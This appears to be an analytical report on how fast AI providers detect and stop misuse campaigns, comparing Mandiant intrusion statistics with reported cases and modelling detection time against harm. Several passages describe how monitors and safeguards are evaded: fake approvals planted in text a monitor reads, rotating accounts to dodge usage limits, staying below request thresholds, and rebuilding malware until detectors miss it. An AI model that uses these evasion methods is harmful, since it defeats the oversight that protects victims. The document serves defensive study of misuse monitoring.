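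The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2023 figures went undetected for 10 days, the lowest median Mandiant had recorded. SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* notes that this still gave many attackers enough time to finish, because Mandiant's own red teams, which test clients' defences by attacking them with permission, typically reach their goals in five to seven days.

The median can also change just because the mix of cases changes. Suppose ransomware is always discovered after five days, and other intrusions take from one to 80 days, spread evenly. If ransomware rises from 20% to 40% of cases, the median falls from about 30 days to 13, even though neither kind of intrusion is discovered any faster.

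The median time to detect a network intrusion fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) says ransomware, which rose from 18% of cases to 23%, probably drove the fall.

The higher share of ransomware can't explain most of the fall in the median, though. In 2022, 42% of intrusions were discovered within a week and half within 16 days, so around the median each extra day accounted for just under 1% of cases. Ransomware then replaced five other cases in every hundred. Even if all five had been discovered immediately, about two of the cases they replaced would have been quick too, so only about three would have moved from the slow half to the fast half. That would lower the median by less than four days. If the five had been discovered only as quickly as ransomware was in 2022, the median would have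 fallen by closer to one day.

Ransomware cases themselves became shorter, which probably mattered more. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) gives their median length as five days in 2023, down from nine. Faster detection may explain part of the drop, but gangs may also have finished their attacks sooner.

The rise in the median in 2025 needs the same caution, because a change in the mix of cases could have caused it even if defenders were as good as before. Ransomware's share of investigations had fallen to 13%. Of the groups that Mandiant encountered, 16% were espionage groups, up from 8% a year earlier.

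Missing records, by contrast, make dwell times look shorter than they were. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If the logs were the only evidence, an intruder who had been present for a year would appear to have arrived three months ago. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network equipment for at least a year.

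All of these statistics cover only organisations that hired Mandiant. They exclude companies that quickly removed an intruder without help and companies that still haven't noticed one.

### What carries over to AI providers

An AI provider's position resembles that of a bank in some ways and that of a hacked company in others.

| | Card fraud | Workplace fraud | Network intrusion | AI misuse campaign |
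|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender can see first | A payment | Documents and accounts | Activity on its own network | Requests, sometimes before any harm |
| Who reports what the defender missed | The cardholder | Staff, customers and suppliers | Police, security firms or the attacker | Occasionally a researcher or another provider |
| Whether the defender learns the loss | Yes | Usually, after an investigation | Partly | Rarely |
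| How the defender ends it | Blocks the card | Dismisses the employee | Removes every way back in | Closes the accounts |

An AI provider's biggest advantage is that it can see the planning. A bank learns nothing about a stolen card until somebody tries to use it, and Mandiant measures detection time only from when the attacker enters the network. The AI provider in the false applicant's case received the request for a CV 35 days before the first day of work. A month's delay can therefore be harmless for an AI provider, even though it can be disastrous for a hospital with an intruder on its network.

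This advantage is smaller than it seems, because planning is weaker evidence than the crime itself. A CV alone doesn't indicate fraud, whereas a payment that the cardholder denies making is almost proof of it. The advantage also disappears when attackers start using the model halfway through an operation, as the users of stolen keys did.

Even so, a provider could sometimes detect a fraud long before the victim does. If Marsh's employer took 122 days to discover the fraud, as in Mandiant's median case, it would find out on 6 August, after paying $44,500 in wages. The provider's monitor raised its alert on 18 May, when the total was $15,500. The employer would save most of the difference if the provider worked out where Marsh was employed and warned the company promptly.

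The provider can also cut off a user immediately, much as a bank can block a card. It doesn't have to search thousands of computers for hidden backdoors, as a hacked company might, or build a case for dismissing an employee. But a banned user may need only a new email address to continue, rather than another victim's card as a thief would.

The lack of complaints is a more serious problem. A cardholder who sees a strange payment knows which bank to call. Someone who loses money to a scam might tell their bank or the police, but will seldom tell the company whose model wrote the messages, because nothing in the messages identifies it. Marsh's employer wouldn't know whether a chatbot helped with the job interview, or which one. The owner of a stolen API key is most like a cardholder, since an unexpected bill may reveal the theft.

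Without complaints, a provider can't easily discover what its monitors miss. In the earlier example, the bank's software appeared to have caught 80% of the fraudulent payments until cardholders' reports brought the figure down to 47%. If a provider's monitors catch 400 of 1,000 campaigns and nobody reports the rest, the provider knows only about those 400, and its monitors appear to have caught every campaign. The 600 missed campaigns also remain in its training data as ordinary use.

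Tips from researchers and other providers fill a little of this gap, as they did for at least two of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported. But these tips tend to concern campaigns that leave public traces, such as articles and radio programmes. A fake employee or a private extortion attempt leaves much less for outsiders to find.

Providers usually don't know the losses a campaign caused, so they can't easily say what faster detection is worth. Fraud examiners can add up what is missing from the books and compare it with how long the fraud lasted. A provider could list how long its banned campaigns ran, but not most of the resulting losses. Without those figures, it would also struggle to decide whether to spend money on catching fake employees two weeks sooner or malware developers two hours sooner.

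The warning about medians applies even more to AI providers, because they ban so many accounts that were never part of a long campaign. If a provider closed 990 mass-produced spam accounts within an hour and ten campaigns after three months, its median would be less than an hour. Readers could learn little from its figures unless it published them separately for different kinds of misuse, as Mandiant does for ransomware and espionage. The provider would also have to say how far back its records go, since with 30-day logs it could see even less of a campaign's history than the organisations that can't trace Brickstorm back beyond 90 days.

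Providers could partly make up for the missing complaints by reviewing accounts at random, much like the surprise audits some employers use. But campaigns are rare. If 100 accounts in a million belong to campaigns, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 random accounts to find one that does.

Copying Mandiant's red teams would be much cheaper. A provider could have trusted testers run imitation campaigns through ordinary accounts, without telling the people who handle alerts, and record how many days and requests pass before somebody notices. Testers might not imitate real criminals very well, and they would have to avoid causing real harm. But the provider would know exactly when each campaign began and would have a record of the ones it never caught.

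## How much harm a given delay allows

Whether two weeks is a long time to detection depends on what the campaign does in those two weeks. Let H(t) be the harm a campaign has done by time t after its first request, and H(end) the harm it would do if nobody stopped it. A provider that cuts off access at time T averts this share of the harm:

1 − H(T)/H(end)

If a scam would have taken $100,000 in total but has taken $30,000 when the provider closes its accounts, the ban averts 70% of the harm. T here is the time to containment, because an alert prevents no harm until someone acts on it. H(end), the total harm without a ban, is always a guess because it describes something that didn't happen, but the shape of the harm curve is often clear enough to be useful.

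The table compares four invented campaigns. The scam does the same amount of harm every day for 100 days. The break-in has one victim and is over in three hours. The software project is useless until day 60, when its owner has a working copy that needs no more help from the model. The propaganda network has no audience until day 70 and then does equal harm each day until day 100.

| Harm averted by stopping after | 1 hour | 1 day | 14 days | 50 days | 80 days |
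|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | Almost 100% | 99% | 86% | 50% | 20% |
| Break-in | Up to 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Software project | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Propaganda network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Cutting the delay from 14 days to one averts another 13% of the scam's harm and makes no difference to the other three.

### Steady harm

The dating-app scheme GTG-15001 most resembles the scam in the table. Its AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, an average of about 1,800 a day. If that rate held throughout the campaign, each week of delay in containing the scheme let them reach about 12,500 more people.

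Harm probably accumulated less evenly than this. Some of the 25,000 had presumably joined before the two weeks began, so new victims may have arrived more slowly than 1,800 a day. People already on the apps were also still losing money. Anthropic found that messages and matches used up a limited quota, which users refilled by buying in-app coins, and that the personas had instructions to lead people through fixed stages of conversation. If the network was growing, each day did more harm than the last, and an early ban would avert more harm than a straight-line estimate suggests.

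### Harm done within hours

Anthropic describes breaches that attackers completed in two to three hours, including some by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014). A provider that reviews its records once a day can't reliably stop these. Even if the review took no time and the provider recognised every attack, the review would happen during a three-hour breach only one time in eight. Otherwise, it would happen about ten and a half hours after the breach ended, on average.

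A daily review can still protect later victims. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban at the end of the first day would have spared about 22 of them.

Some thefts also take longer than the break-in that makes them possible. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and then copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers, which took about 34 hours. At least one daily review would have fallen within that time, though the reviewer would still have had to recognise the attack.

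### Harm that outlasts the ban

A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service (GTG-50027). It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had Claude remove the warrant requirement from that feature. The agency runs the platform on its own premises with a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended the design work but not the surveillance.

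For a campaign like this, H(t) should include all the harm that will follow even if the provider ends access at time t. The curve then stays low while the user is building the software and jumps when the software can work without the provider. A ban averts most of the harm if it comes even a day before the jump, but after the jump it prevents only later improvements to the software.

The weapons group in Yemen (GTG-87001) was harder to place on such a curve. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. By the time of the ban, it had built an offline simulation toolkit that needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and its rocket test seems to have failed. The group kept its tools after the ban but could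 no longer use Claude to find its mistakes. This ban probably averted a larger share of the harm than the one in Mali, although nobody outside the group knows how much work remained.

### Harm that comes late

A provider can take weeks to find a propaganda operation and still act before most of the harm, because propaganda does little harm until people see it and building an audience takes time. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics (GTG-84005) ran about a thousand fake accounts that each behaved like an ordinary user for a while before joining a campaign. In Kenya, an operator was already preparing posts for the 2027 general election.

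The ratings in Anthropic's report fit this pattern. It rated eight influence operations on the six-level Breakout Scale, and only one was placed above Category Three. The fake-news network GTG-54002 kept its access for at least 81 days after its synchronised articles appeared, but reached only Category Two.

The bans don't deserve all the credit for limiting the harm. Anthropic says most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. Many of these operations might have kept failing if nobody had stopped them, in which case even bans that prevented all further harm would have prevented very little.

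For operators who already have an audience, harm starts with the first broadcast and builds up steadily, so each day of delay allows about as much harm as it does with the dating apps. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, for example, had a daily radio programme, and an employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude to write captions and scripts, at least one of which went on air.

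### The race between harm and detection

A provider rarely knows when a campaign will do its harm or when it will detect the campaign. A simple model treats both times as random, with a mean time to harm of M and a mean time to detection of D. In any short interval dt, the chance that the harm happens is dt/M and the chance that the provider detects the campaign is dt/D, however long the campaign has been running, so both times follow exponential distributions.

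Whichever happens first decides the race. The two chances are in the ratio 1/M to 1/D, so the probability that detection comes first is

(1/D) / (1/M + 1/D) = M/(M + D)

This assumes that a ban follows the alert immediately. If it doesn't, D should include the wait.

If a breach takes three hours on average and detection takes 14 days (336 hours), the probability of detecting the breach before it is finished is 3/339, or about 1%. If detection takes one hour, the probability is 3/4, or 75%. For a 90-day project with detection in 14 days, it is 90/104, or 87%.

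The formula also shows that to detect nine in ten campaigns before they cause harm, a provider needs a mean detection time of at most a ninth of the mean time to harm. That is 20 minutes for the breach and ten days for the project. Nuclear inspectors similarly base their detection targets on the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts.

Under the exponential model, a breach that typically takes three hours occasionally finishes in five minutes, which may be too pessimistic. If the breach always takes L hours, the probability of detecting it in time is 1 − e^(−L/D). The next table compares the two assumptions.

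| Campaign | Mean time to detection | Chance of winning if time to harm is exponential | Chance of winning if time to harm is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour breach | 14 days | 1% | 1% |
| Three-hour breach | 1 hour | 75% | 95% |
| 90-day project | 14 days | 87% | Over 99% |

Ruling out early harm helps a fast provider a lot and a slow one hardly at all.

The model is also too optimistic because it allows an alert on the first request. If the monitor instead needs at least two hours of activity to gather enough evidence, and then takes another hour on average, its chance of catching a fixed three-hour breach drops from 95% to 63%. If it needs more than three hours, the chance is zero.

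If the time to harm is exponentially distributed with mean M, a minimum wait of m before detection multiplies the chance of stopping the harm in time by e^(−m/M). For a project that takes 90 days on average to cause harm, that chance is 87% when detection takes 14 days on average. The false applicant's requests were not conclusive until day 50, and adding a 50-day minimum wait before those 14 days lowers the chance to 50%. Even detection on day 50 would have been too late for the false applicant's employer, which started paying wages on day 35.

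If a monitor needs a minimum number of requests to detect misuse, a slow attacker may never reach it. An agent that sends one request a minute would finish a three-hour breach after 180 requests, too few for a monitor that needs 450.

### How fast is fast enough

The useful speeds below include the time it takes to ban the account or otherwise stop the activity. The figures for break-ins and software projects are the speeds needed to stop nine out of ten in time.

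| Type of harm | Useful detection speed | Can monitoring alone reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, such as the dating apps | Days, with each day saved worth about the same | Yes, if the provider can link the accounts |
| A single three-hour break-in | About 20 minutes | Only if software acts without waiting for a reviewer |
| A series of break-ins | Hours to a day | Often for later victims, rarely for the first |
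| Lasting, such as surveillance or weapons software | Before the software works, or about ten days for a 90-day project | Often for long projects, if early requests reveal enough |
| One dangerous answer, such as working malware | Before the user receives it | No |
| Late, such as propaganda without an audience | Weeks, sometimes months | Usually |

The half-hour review in the earlier staffing example takes longer than the 20-minute limit allows. Either software has to stop the activity without human review, which will cause wrongful refusals, or something else has to prevent or slow the attack.

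*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. The developer promises to fix failing safeguards, or restrict access, within one month of seeing that the risk is on course to exceed the limit.

In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a month is soon enough because it concerns novices who need at least two weeks, and possibly months, to cause large-scale harm. They simulate a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any question, appearing suddenly. The risk crosses the limit three months later. They make clear that these numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to replace them with its own. They also say that a month would be too slow if the harm took only days, and they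 leave open how to handle such fast threats.

### What has to act earlier

Refusals and blocking classifiers act before the user gets an answer, so they can prevent harm without the provider first detecting a campaign. They seem to have made a real difference in several of the September 2026 cases. Classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to Claude's weakest models, and Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it, but this evidence is limited because the company may have missed some activity.

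Blocking fails when each request looks harmless, but even an unreliable block can give a monitor more time to detect misuse. Clymer and colleagues model safeguards as a delay. A user who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. They also treat a ban as a delay, equal to the time needed to get a new account.

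Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, the project takes ten days, and a provider with a mean detection time of 14 days has a 42% chance of stopping it. If safeguards force the novice to spend another 30 days looking for jailbreaks, the chance rises to 74%. Failed jailbreak attempts may also give the monitor more evidence, which would raise the chance further.

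Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, also slow the attacker down. If a limit stretched the three-hour breach to 12 hours, a provider that detects breaches in an hour on average would stop 92% of them instead of 75%. A provider that takes 14 days on average would stop 3% instead of 1%. Slowing attackers therefore helps much more when the provider already detects breaches quickly.

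Slowing every customer's agents to a quarter of their speed would be very unpopular, but a provider could slow only the accounts that trigger an early alert. If it cut an attacker's speed to a tenth after ten minutes, the remaining 170 minutes of work would take about 28 hours, which is plenty of time for a reviewer to read the case. An innocent customer would be slowed for an afternoon rather than banned. But the attacker could switch accounts, as the fake-news operator in Bangladesh did, rotating through 29 of them partly to get around usage limits.

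**Vetted access** gives the most dangerous capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has confirmed, so the check happens before the first request. Anthropic concludes from its toxin and venom cases that this is the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities. That seems right for the most capable models, though the policy will disadvantage good researchers who lack a well-known employer.

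A provider that vets its users still needs to monitor them, because criminals can steal a vetted user's access. The criminal GTG-50020 ran fake verification pages that passed victims through a real identity check and then captured the approved session. The same criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

### When banned users go elsewhere

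All these calculations assume that cutting off access ends the campaign. If the users switch to another model, a faster ban may only change which company's model they use.

There is good evidence that many people who misuse a model can switch to another. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more and more of the people it banned seemed to be using several models. In February 2026, it added that they may use different models at different stages of their work. One user in China, whom Anthropic banned for building software to plan attacks on air defences (GTG-17002), had already connected that software to a model on an internal network. After giving up on Fable, Zhipu's staff chose other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

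Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make misuse harder to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove these models' safeguards much more easily and then run the models without oversight. Providers cannot ban a user from a model that runs on the user's own computer.

But switching to an open-weight model has drawbacks for malicious users. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper about tracing agents to the people who run them, argues that they choose hosted models for the same reasons as everybody else: hosted models are easy to use and the most capable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes expertise, so well-resourced groups are the most likely to misuse them. Others can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but the company can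 also keep records and close accounts.

The behavior of banned users is probably better evidence than either argument. People buy stolen keys, run thousands of fake accounts and return within days of a ban, which suggests that the alternatives are not as good. But the virology platform came back to Claude for programming while sending its biology questions to more permissive models, so a substitute was apparently good enough for the most worrying part of the work.

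A ban still protects some people even if the operators switch to a fairly good substitute. Suppose the dating-app scheme would have run for 90 days, reaching 1,800 new people a day, and the provider stops it on day 30. If the operators don't switch to another model, the ban spares 108,000 people. If they take five days to switch, and then reach only 1,200 people a day because the new model is less convincing, the ban spares 42,000, or 39% as many. If they switch the same evening to an equally good model, the ban spares almost nobody.

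The provider can further limit the harm by warning other companies. The dating-app network used models from several developers for different jobs, and Anthropic shared its findings with those developers. Warning other companies doesn't help when the operators run a model themselves.

### What late detection is still good for

A provider that detects an attack too late to stop it can sometimes still reduce the harm by warning the victims. In the hacktivist case GTG-50029, the attacker hid a backdoor among a website's font files and also infected the backups, so restoring the site from them would have let the attacker back in. An ordinary clean-up could easily miss this, but a provider with a record of the attacker's session may know which files to check.

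Theft also does much of its damage after the break-in. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. A warning a week after such a theft can't recover the data, but it still lets banks cancel any cards the thieves haven't sold or used. Warnings are much less useful in a case like Mali's, where the victims are millions of phone users and the culprit is their own government's intelligence service.

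Detecting a campaign late can still help a provider catch the next one sooner. Anthropic says it used its weapons investigations to improve its safeguards, and it recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also built automatic detection for the behaviour it saw in the Central African, Kenyan and Bangladeshi influence operations.

This works only if attackers repeat themselves, as the people who tested Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor did. One of their tricks was to plant fake approvals in the text the monitor read, and the monitor caught it in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Outside of testing, GTG-50020 also repeated itself, using one method on 30 companies.

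Determined groups change their methods, however. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. A group could test a provider's classifiers in a similar way, so what a provider learns from one case may not stay useful for long. No provider has published how much sooner it catches a campaign after investigating a similar one, although providers could easily compare the dates.

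The case for deterrence is weaker. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, expects the risk of early detection to discourage states from diverting nuclear material. In its glossary, the agency calls this effect "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to grow with its ability to detect diversion. However, a state caught diverting uranium may face sanctions or worse, while most banned AI users lose only a subscription.

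Some operators may worry more about being named in public. Anthropic traced the fake-news network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. Businesses that sell influence discreetly could lose clients if they are named. An intelligence service has much less reason to care, and a criminal who uses stolen keys may never be identified.
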